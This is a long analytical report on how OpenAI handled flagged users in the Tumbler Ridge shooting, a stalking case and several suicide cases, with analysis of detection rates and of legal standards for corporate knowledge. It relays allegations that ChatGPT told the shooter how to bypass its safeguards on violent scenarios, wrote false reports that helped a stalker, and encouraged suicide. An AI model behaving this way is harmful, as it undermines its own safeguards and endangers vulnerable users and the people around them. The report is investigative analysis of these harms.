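After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had software for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards on violent scenarios. A new account also starts with no history, so a ban can leave a conversation-level detector without the evidence it had gathered.

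The victims' lawyers and OpenAI disagree about who decided against calling the police. In April 2026, seven families alleged that a safety team had recommended the call and that the company's leaders rejected it, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Thirty more plaintiffs sued on 2 September. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They say that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone reporting to him made the decision, and that Sam Altman ratified it. They make this claim "on information and belief", so they may have no direct evidence for it.

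Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations concerns played a part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not specifically deny that some employees wanted to call the police.

Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Newton in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*. In apologising, he accepted that OpenAI should have contacted the police, but nobody can know what they would have done with a report in June 2025.

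OpenAI has since loosened its standard. O'Leary wrote that reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She wrote that some of the work on these rules took place "several months" before her letter, so part of it may have preceded the shooting. If so, checking old flags against the new rules might have alerted police to the account in time.

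Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked for a check of that kind. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued instead for more openness about how companies make these decisions. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, pointed out that proposals to restrict access to chatbots do not specify what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behaviour.

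The shooter's ChatGPT conversations may soon show how clear the warning was. OpenAI had refused to give them to British Columbia's government, according to the province's attorney general (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In November the company asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chats sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). A judge in California has now ordered their release (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

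### An account that came back

In another case, OpenAI banned a user and then let him return. His former girlfriend, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that he had cured sleep apnoea and helped him stalk her. She says it wrote dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026), a request for an emergency court order, sets out the history. The firm's founder, Jay Edelson, also represents the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families.

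| Date | What happened, according to Doe |
|---|---|
| About 28 August 2025 | OpenAI deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity |
| Date not given | OpenAI rejected his appeal after what it described as a careful review |
| The next day | OpenAI restored the account and apologised for the inconvenience |
| 13 November 2025 | Doe reported him to OpenAI by name as her stalker |
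| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" |
| January 2026 | Police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault |
| 8 April 2026 | A court ordered his release because of a procedural failure by the state |
| 9 April 2026 | OpenAI agreed to suspend his account after Doe's lawyers contacted it |

The evidence for the ban and its reversal is fairly good, because the man copied Doe on his emails with OpenAI and her lawyers filed the emails in court. The lawyers do not give OpenAI's reason for restoring the account. A second reviewer may have decided that the weapons flag was a false alarm. Because the flag did not concern stalking, that reviewer could have been right about weapons and still have restored a stalker's access to ChatGPT.

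Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI restored the account despite "clear indications" that the man was targeting a particular person. According to their chronology, he emailed one of the reports about Doe to OpenAI's safety team only after he regained access. Before then, a reviewer would have had to find the reports in his chats.

Her November complaint is stronger evidence against the company. She had named the man and described what he was doing, so OpenAI did not need a classifier to infer the danger. Doe says she heard nothing after the first reply and saw no action, and that the account was still unrestricted the following April. OpenAI may have taken steps she couldn't see, but evidently it had not closed the account. When it agreed to suspend the account, it said the suspension was "pending a full review" and did not commit to warning other possible victims or working with the police.

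### Danger to others and danger to oneself

OpenAI's standard for calling the police covers harm "to others", so a suicidal user does not meet it, however certain the reviewers are of the risk. OpenAI kept this distinction in its April 2026 account of its safety policies, under which ChatGPT directs users at risk of self-harm to outside support and, in the most serious cases, to emergency help.

The law also treats risk to others differently from risk of suicide in some cases. British Columbia's lawsuit relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision about a therapist's duty to protect someone his patient later killed. Sharma (2026) stresses in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend the duty to require warning parents about their daughter's risk of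 suicide.

There are good reasons to treat a planned attack differently from a risk of suicide. The target of an attack may not know they need protection, whereas a chatbot can ask a suicidal user directly what help they would accept. Reporting a suicidal user also takes privacy away from the person the report is supposed to help, and may lead them to hide suicidal thoughts next time. Alice Carrier told ChatGPT that she would not call a crisis line because such services call the police or hang up.

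These reasons are weaker for a child, whose parents would normally expect to hear of a suicide attempt, and for a person who seems to want rescue. Adam Raine wrote that he wanted to leave evidence in his room so that someone would try to stop him, and Joshua Enneking's lawyers believe that he waited hours for help. A company with a rule against calling the police could still contact someone else.

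A case can also involve both violence toward others and a risk of suicide. Van Rootselaar attacked others and then killed herself. Doe says the harassment twice led her to consider suicide, but a self-harm classifier run only on her stalker's messages would not be expected to detect that risk.

### Millions of flags a week

Any plan to contact someone must consider how many people a detector would flag. The starting point is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15 per cent of weekly users, which the company presented as an initial analysis of something difficult to measure.

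ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose a detector screened all of them with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99.5 per cent specificity, which would be very good for this task. It would correctly flag 1.08 million people a week and wrongly flag about 4 million, so 21 per cent of its flags would be correct.

The audience has since grown, and Friar (2026) wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week. CTV News notes that this figure covers all the company's AI products, so a billion is an upper estimate for ChatGPT at that date. The last column below adds a second check with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, and assumes that its errors are independent of the first check's.

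| Each week | 800 million users | 1 billion users | 1 billion, with a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People showing explicit signs | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,080,000 | 1,350,000 | 1,215,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3,994,000 | 4,992,500 | 249,625 |
| Missed | 120,000 | 150,000 | 285,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 21% | 21% | 83% |

More users add work without changing the precision. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 6.3 million flags in the middle column would take about 26,000 full-time reviewers. The second check removes most of the false alarms but still leaves nearly 1.5 million cases a week and almost doubles the number of people missed. It would probably do worse in practice, because two programs reading the same ambiguous message tend to make the same mistake.

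False alarms are only part of the problem, because even a perfect detector would flag 1.5 million people, most of whom do not need the police. Robert Litman estimated three or four deaths per hundred people at high risk. If that rate held for everyone the first detector correctly flagged, fewer than one in a hundred of all the people it flagged would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

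The 0.15 per cent estimate has the same weakness. If OpenAI had simply counted the flags from a detector this accurate, it would have found signs of suicidal planning in 0.63 per cent of users, about four times the true share. OpenAI does not give the error rates behind its estimate, so the real number could be well above or below 1.5 million people.

OpenAI currently refers people to the police on a far smaller scale. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company made over 200 referrals that quarter, or about fifteen a week, and gave no baseline for comparison. If it reported only 1 per cent of the correct suicide flags in the middle column, it would refer 13,500 people a week, nearly 900 times as many.

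A large number of cases does not always prevent a company from reporting them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, or about 4,900 a week. But that organisation exists to receive such reports, and software can match known abuse images against a database. The United States has no comparable organisation for reports of suicide risk, and a reviewer reading about someone's wish to die has to make a much less certain judgement.

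### What acting has done elsewhere

In 2017, Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts. Trained reviewers read what the software flagged and could contact local emergency services. That November, the company reported that this had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. Facebook showed that a very large platform could combine automated detection with human review and emergency calls, but the figures do not show how many of these people were in danger or whether the visits helped them.

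American schools deal with false alarms more routinely. Many use programs such as Gaggle, which scans pupils' documents and messages for signs of self-harm or violence. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the software had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged nearly two-thirds of them non-issues. RAND Corporation researchers who reviewed this kind of monitoring in 2023 heard from school staff about pupils it had helped, but found very little research on whether it prevents suicide.

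A chatbot company usually has to rely on strangers, whereas a school can send a counsellor who knows the pupil. In many places those strangers are armed police officers. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States records signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. That figure covers many kinds of encounter, so it doesn't measure the risk of a single welfare check, which is probably small. But with thousands of mistaken visits a week, even a small risk could lead to deaths among people who had never been suicidal.

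Crisis lines call the emergency services sparingly. The American 988 line says that fewer than 2 per cent of its calls lead to an emergency dispatch, and its counsellors talk with the caller first. A company that sent the police based on a flag and a ten-minute reading would be using the most forceful response with less information than those counsellors have.

### When the chatbot disappears

Closing a suicidal user's account is simpler than calling anyone, but it could also do harm. The man in Doe's case told OpenAI that access to his account was "a matter of life or death". Doe believes that regaining access confirmed his delusions. If she is right, both the ban and its reversal may have made him worse.

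There is some broader evidence that people can grieve the loss of a chatbot. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that this feeling was associated with signs of mourning. Judd and colleagues, who had therapists play suicidal clients, warned that a chatbot's withdrawal can make a person feel dismissed. Joe Ceccanti, whose family is suing OpenAI, had a breakdown after giving up ChatGPT, according to the lawyers, though he was already delusional by then.

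None of these cases measures what happens when a company suddenly cuts off a suicidal user. The Replika users lost a feature, the therapists were acting, and Ceccanti stopped by his own choice. The cases still give companies a reason to hand the user over to someone else before ending a conversation. A ban without that handover removes the crisis advice along with the harmful replies, and a user who opens another account may reach a chatbot with no record of the danger.

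OpenAI has become more willing to end chats about violence. Rijo reported in November 2026 that the company could end conversations fixated on violence and would withhold practical weapons details from teenagers even when they showed no violent intent. Both steps reduce what an attacker might learn. But ending a chat with a suicidal person may cut them off from the only place where they have said they are in danger.

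### Parents, trusted contacts and crisis lines

OpenAI's newer measures bring in another person without calling the police. Parents can receive alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs, and adults can enrol in Trusted Contact. Neither would have helped the adults in the death cases unless they had signed up.

The parental alerts performed poorly in their first substantial outside test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes more than 4,000 test prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers in August 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, and takes money from some of the companies it evaluates. Its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an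 alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) emphasises the low number of alerts. Two in 450 is not a detection rate, because several prompts can belong to one conversation and many may not have warranted an alert. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, because Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026) reported that some of those conversations lasted up to an hour.

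The institute suspects that the alerts depend on a user's accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI told Fried that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Either explanation fits the results, because an account with weeks of history has also had time to link. Testers could find out which is right by linking new accounts, waiting a few days and then disclosing an immediate plan. Even if OpenAI is right, families may believe for several hours that the alerts are working when they are not.

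A history requirement would be a reasonable way to reduce false alarms about mild remarks, but it would be dangerous to apply it to an explicit statement of intent, which needs a response the first time. It would also fail a teenager who opened a new account during a crisis. Teenagers who register as adults may never get the alerts. The institute's adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers wrote that they were thirteen. OpenAI says it relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age.

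Crisis-line links reach far more people because they don't require enrolment, a reviewer or a second person, but the chatbot still has to offer them. After the August launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the institute's testers considered necessary. OpenAI replied that its own larger dataset showed more hotline information appearing for users under eighteen during the test period. Both claims can be true, because ChatGPT could display hotline information more often overall and still omit it in many of the conversations that call for it.

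Showing users a crisis-line number also doesn't mean they will call it. In a randomised trial published in 2019, the support platform Koko gave some users ordinary crisis-line details, while others also went through a short exchange about their reasons for not using them. The second group was 23 per cent more likely to report having used the services. The result relies on self-reports and does not show whether fewer users attempted suicide, but it suggests that a chatbot should explore an objection like Alice Carrier's, perhaps suggesting a text service or talking to a friend instead, rather than drop the subject.

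OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A count of alerts and hotline displays would show how often the company acted. To judge whether acting helped, researchers would also need to know how quickly the alerts arrived, how many of them the families considered justified, and whether the user was safer in the following weeks.

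## Does an automated flag mean that the company knew?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees had read the messages, but in the suicide cases the families can so far show only that software flagged the messages. Whether a classifier's flag counts as the company's knowledge could affect which claims succeed and how much a jury could award.

Lawyers distinguish between actual knowledge, which is what a party knew, and constructive knowledge, which is what the law treats it as knowing because it should have found out. It also matters whether the company knew that a particular user was at risk. OpenAI could know that some of its users were suicidal without knowing that Adam Raine was.

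### What each claim requires

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in 2025. He says ChatGPT had encouraged his religious delusions. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) shows how lawyers' arguments about what a company knew differ from claim to claim. The table covers his main claims, and a negligent entrustment claim from another case, under California law.

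| Claim | What the company must have known | What a flag could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | Nothing | That an automatic response was feasible |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | A risk that was known or knowable at the time of sale | A general risk, if there were many flags |
| Negligence | That harm was reasonably foreseeable | That this user's danger was foreseeable |
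| Negligent entrustment | That this user was likely to use the product dangerously, or facts that should have revealed it | A reason to investigate the user |
| Aiding suicide (Penal Code 401) | Enough to aid, advise or encourage a suicide deliberately | Little, unless a person acted on it |
| Punitive damages | A danger that a senior person consciously disregarded | Little, unless that person knew how the company handled flags |

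What the company knew matters least in a design-defect claim. Even if nobody there knew of the danger, a jury can find a product defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.

In his failure-to-warn claim, Lines alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known" of severe risks, partly from its "moderation technology capabilities". Elsewhere he alleges "actual knowledge of specific dangers through their moderation systems". But the dangers he lists, such as emotional dependency, concern users in general, and he does not claim that anyone at OpenAI had read about his own condition.

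Foreseeability should be the easiest part of a negligence claim for the families to prove. By May 2024 OpenAI had published instructions for conversations with suicidal users, so it foresaw that such people would use ChatGPT. It is harder to establish what a reasonable company would have done for them.

Section 401 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. Lines uses it in a civil claim, arguing that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful because a human would face prosecution for writing what ChatGPT wrote. Gibson (2026) reports in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* that private suits filed in October 2026 also allege manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide.

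The word "deliberately" in section 401 is a serious obstacle for the families. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a section 401 claim over an Ozzy Osbourne song, partly because the defendants had not aimed the song at a particular listener's suicide. ChatGPT does address one person, and its replies can depend on what that person has disclosed. But the families would still need to show that somebody acted deliberately, and a model's internal representation of danger is not a human intention. Involuntary manslaughter requires less, because a person can commit it by acting "without due caution and circumspection".

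Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, have the strictest knowledge requirement. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires a plaintiff to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct done with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or ratified the conduct, or employed someone they knew was unfit, with the same disregard for safety. California's Supreme Court defines managing agents as people with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy.

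An unopened flag cannot satisfy that rule on its own. A senior manager who knew that the software flagged thousands of suicidal users, and decided that nobody would act on the flags, might satisfy it without having heard of Adam. The best evidence for punitive damages would therefore be internal emails and design decisions, not the scores on one account. Lines also alleges that Sam Altman, an officer, took charge of GPT-4o's safety testing and cut it to a few days against his experts' advice. One paragraph of that claim refers to "Sam's death", although Lines is alive and is named Michael. The lawyers seem to have copied it from another suit, so similar allegations in several complaints are not independent evidence.

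### From a score to the company's knowledge

The argument that OpenAI knew has three steps:

1. OpenAI's software registered that a user was in danger.
2. The software belongs to OpenAI.
3. Therefore, OpenAI knew that the user was in danger.

The first step overstates what a flag means, because a flag marks a type of content and may be a false alarm. Hundreds of flags on one account would be much stronger evidence than one, if the software produced them while the user was alive. The public record does not establish that the software produced the 377 flags in Adam's case before he died.

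The second step is sound. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A newer California law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot blame ChatGPT as an independent person. But the California law is about responsibility for harm, and companies can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability.

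The conclusion doesn't follow from those two steps. A company normally learns things through its people. If a reviewer reads a suicidal message as part of the job, the law generally treats the company as knowing what the reviewer knows. A program that is only an instrument has no knowledge to pass on. Its flag, like an unopened letter, shows what the company could have learned.

A company can have constructive knowledge of a flag that no employee read. Section 1202 of California's Commercial Code treats an organisation as having notice of information from the time it would have reached the right person if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence includes maintaining "reasonable routines" for passing on significant information. The rule covers commercial transactions, but the same reasoning suits negligence. A company that runs a suicide classifier but assigns nobody to read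 its results may have failed to maintain a reasonable routine.

Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute about currency trades made by computer programs at mistaken prices. The majority examined the programmer's state of mind to decide what one side knew. A court applying that approach to ChatGPT would examine what OpenAI's engineers and managers expected when they decided what a flag would do. *Quoine* is a foreign decision about contracts and predictable software, so it would not bind a California judge.

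A person's report to the company is stronger evidence of knowledge than any flag. In the stalking case, Doe's lawsuit begins with a claim of negligent entrustment, meaning that OpenAI gave a dangerous person access to its product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. If Doe's emails are authentic, she had notified the company five months earlier, in November.

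### What other areas of law treat as knowledge

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the Islamic State. The US Supreme Court accepted that the companies knew the group used their platforms, but unanimously rejected the claim. It found that the relatives had not shown that the companies knowingly helped with that attack, and it described the companies' failure to remove the group as largely passive.

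*Taamneh* helps OpenAI most against a claim that it should have called someone, and less against a claim about harmful replies, because OpenAI's own product wrote those replies. The case also concerned a federal law on aiding terrorism, which requires more knowledge than ordinary negligence does.

Copyright law has a middle category called red-flag knowledge. A website can lose its protection from liability for users' uploads if it knows of facts that make an infringement obvious and does not remove the material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that those facts must concern specific clips, not the general presence of pirated videos. A website also cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge of a particular infringement. By that standard, Adam's plain reports of suicide attempts would have been red flags to anyone who read them, but his parents would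 still need to show that someone read them or that OpenAI deliberately arranged for nobody to do so.

The federal duty to report child abuse material depends on "actual knowledge", and the law does not require companies to search for it. Courts have disagreed about how much can be learned from an automated match. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee viewing the files. Partly for that reason, a federal appeals court in California held that investigators needed a warrant to open them. Another appeals court had ruled the other way in *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that such a match is almost certain to be correct.

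These two cases concern police searches, so neither decides what counts as a company's knowledge in a civil lawsuit. The reasoning in *Miller* is also hard to extend to suicide cases, because a self-harm score is far less certain than a match with a known image.

### General knowledge and the dates

To show that OpenAI knew about the general risk, Lines cites the company's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania. He calculates that the 0.07 per cent with possible signs of psychosis or mania represent about 800,000 of 800 million weekly users, but the correct number is 560,000.

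A bigger problem for Lines is that OpenAI published those estimates in October 2025, months after his suicide attempt and Adam's death. The estimates cannot prove what the company knew that spring, though internal documents might show that it had similar numbers earlier.

The estimates predate the death of Mathias Habib in April 2026. His lawyers' announcement mentioned no explicit disclosure, but his father's lawsuit reportedly does. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes an allegation that Mathias asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself, and that it later helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If the allegation is true, his case includes a clear risk signal as well as a well-documented general risk, but it still lacks evidence that a person at OpenAI knew about him.

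A company may know that a user is at risk of suicide without knowing that they might hurt someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his estate is suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to pause or dismiss the case because the mother's estate had a similar one in state court, but he refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his reasoning that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between suicide and violence towards others.

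### Defences that do not depend on knowledge

Even if OpenAI knew that a user was suicidal, it could argue that it had no duty to help. American law generally does not require a bystander to rescue a stranger. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help, and that knowing about the danger did not by itself create one.

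The families' best response is that OpenAI was more than a bystander. A person whose own conduct creates or increases a danger can owe a duty of care, and the families allege that ChatGPT's replies did that. This argument is much stronger for Adam, who reportedly received technical help, than for someone ChatGPT answered kindly without alerting anyone. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues both that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

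The families must also prove causation, and courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain between a defendant's carelessness and a death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said a careless defendant can still be liable if the harm left the person unable to control the impulse to die, but normally not if the person understood the act and could have resisted. The court was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious distress. The families therefore need evidence about each person's state of mind as well as about OpenAI's software.

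OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company's court filing cites a ban on using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". In the same filing, OpenAI blames "unforeseeable" use, among other things. These arguments conflict, because a company that bans a use has foreseen it. A jury could still find that Adam shared some responsibility. Jay Edelson, his family's lawyer, told Claims Journal that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

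Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over content that other people provide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) predicts that AI companies will consider this defence. The defence fits ChatGPT's replies poorly because OpenAI's model generates them. Companies have also argued that the First Amendment protects their users' right to receive a chatbot's words. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that a victim's widow in the Florida State University case answered that free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct.

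What OpenAI knew could matter more if courts decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a judge rejected the product liability claims but let negligence claims continue. If a judge did the same in the ChatGPT cases, the families would lose the claims that require the least proof of what OpenAI knew.

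Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers cannot say exactly why a generative AI model chose particular words. The National Law Review suggests that this could also make design claims difficult, because it may be hard to identify the faulty part of a language model or to prove that a better design was feasible. This difficulty hardly applies to the rules that determine whether a flag triggers a banner or alerts a reviewer, because engineers write those rules and can change them.

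### Could better detection create more liability?

If a flag counted as knowledge, a company could reduce its legal risk by removing the classifier. Early internet law created a similar incentive. In 1991, a New York federal court held that CompuServe, which did not review its forums, was not liable for a defamatory post it did not know about. Four years later, a state court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher, partly because it used screening software and moderators. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to stop companies from being penalised for moderating.

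Constructive knowledge, which covers what a company should have known, weakens the incentive to avoid detecting suicide risk. If other chatbot companies run suicide classifiers, a jury could decide that a reasonable company would have one too. A company that switched off a working detector to avoid learning about its users would also create evidence of conscious disregard.

A company has a stronger incentive to avoid measures that go beyond basic detection. It might not save scores, count flags by user or ask staff to study what happened afterwards, because each creates records that a plaintiff could request. California law partly protects companies that improve safety after an injury, because under section 1151 of its Evidence Code a plaintiff cannot use those improvements to prove negligence. But the state's Supreme Court has held that this protection does not cover strict liability, so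 the families might be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence of a defective design.

A better rule would base liability on what a company did after its system flagged danger. It could protect a company that followed a reasonable procedure, even if the person died, and hold a company that ignored the flag to a stricter standard. Companies would then have a reason to detect danger and to respond to it.

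### The cases in December 2026

The main California cases are coordinated as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. One judge makes shared decisions about evidence and law, but each family keeps its own claim. San Francisco County Superior Court coordinated the first twelve cases on 3 February in its *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it.

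The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over and stopped the parties from filing motions to force the exchange of evidence, though they still had to discuss existing disputes over it. This affected the Raines' ability to obtain OpenAI's records, which could show whether software flagged Adam's messages while he was alive.

By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, and none has produced a reported ruling on whether an automated flag gives the company knowledge of a user's danger. Microsoft is also a defendant. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that lawyers expected the suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee (MLex, *San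 Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

The most relevant earlier ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of his mother's claims go ahead. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, says the judge also accepted the allegation that Google had actual knowledge of the harms inherent in the chatbot as sufficient. That allegation concerned a general danger, and the judge did not find that it was true. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test the ruling, which does not bind California's courts.

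State governments are pursuing a different theory, based on what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known about the dangers. Texas has also filed a consumer protection suit (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

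These suits do not depend on proving that OpenAI knew about a particular user, because a state can argue that a safety claim was misleading given what the company knew about its products in general. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable and alleges that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". Apart from OpenAI's public statements, the Attorney General makes the allegations on information and belief. The complaint describes chatbots as providing "an online service", which OpenAI might quote in the product liability cases.

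### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. Most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, after the deaths of Adam Raine and most of the others.

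From 1 July 2027, California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, and their reports must describe how they detect and respond to it. The only number they have to report is how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The law also lets people injured by a violation sue.

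An earlier version of the law would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to submit to independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under the final law, a company that detected 1,000 cases and issued 100 referrals would report the same number as one that detected 100 cases and issued a referral in each, so the public would not see the 900 cases that the first company detected but did not refer.

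It is also unclear whether the law covers ChatGPT. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, it applies to systems that can give human-like responses and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but exempts bots used for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT's memory and conversational style seem to fit that definition. However, a legislative analysis of a later draft contrasted companion chatbots with "general-use models such as ChatGPT", so OpenAI could argue that lawmakers did not mean to include ChatGPT. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services.

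## How have technology firms treated internal evidence that users were being harmed?

Long before the chatbot lawsuits, critics accused social media companies and an online retailer of having evidence of harm and doing too little about it. Most of that evidence described large groups. A survey can show that a product makes some share of its users feel worse without identifying any of them, whereas a flag on a chatbot conversation identifies a specific account, sometimes while the person is still typing.

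*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the fullest public account of how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treated internal evidence of harm. The brief, by six American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, quotes internal messages and sworn testimony, but the districts' lawyers chose the passages.

### Meta's research on its users

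In 2019 Meta surveyed 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17. One in five said the app made them feel worse about themselves. Of those who had wanted to kill themselves, 6 per cent said the feeling had started on Instagram. The public learned of this and related research in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents to Congress and the press.

The best-known finding was that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". Another internal presentation had a more careful wording, that 32 per cent of teenage girls reported that Instagram deepened bad feelings they already had about their bodies. The better-known wording omits that these girls already felt bad. Both findings rely on the girls' own explanations of their feelings.

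Meta responded to the leak by publishing the presentations with notes that stressed their limits. One of the researchers testified that the notes made it "sound like I was just guessing". Another employee accepted that Meta had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally.

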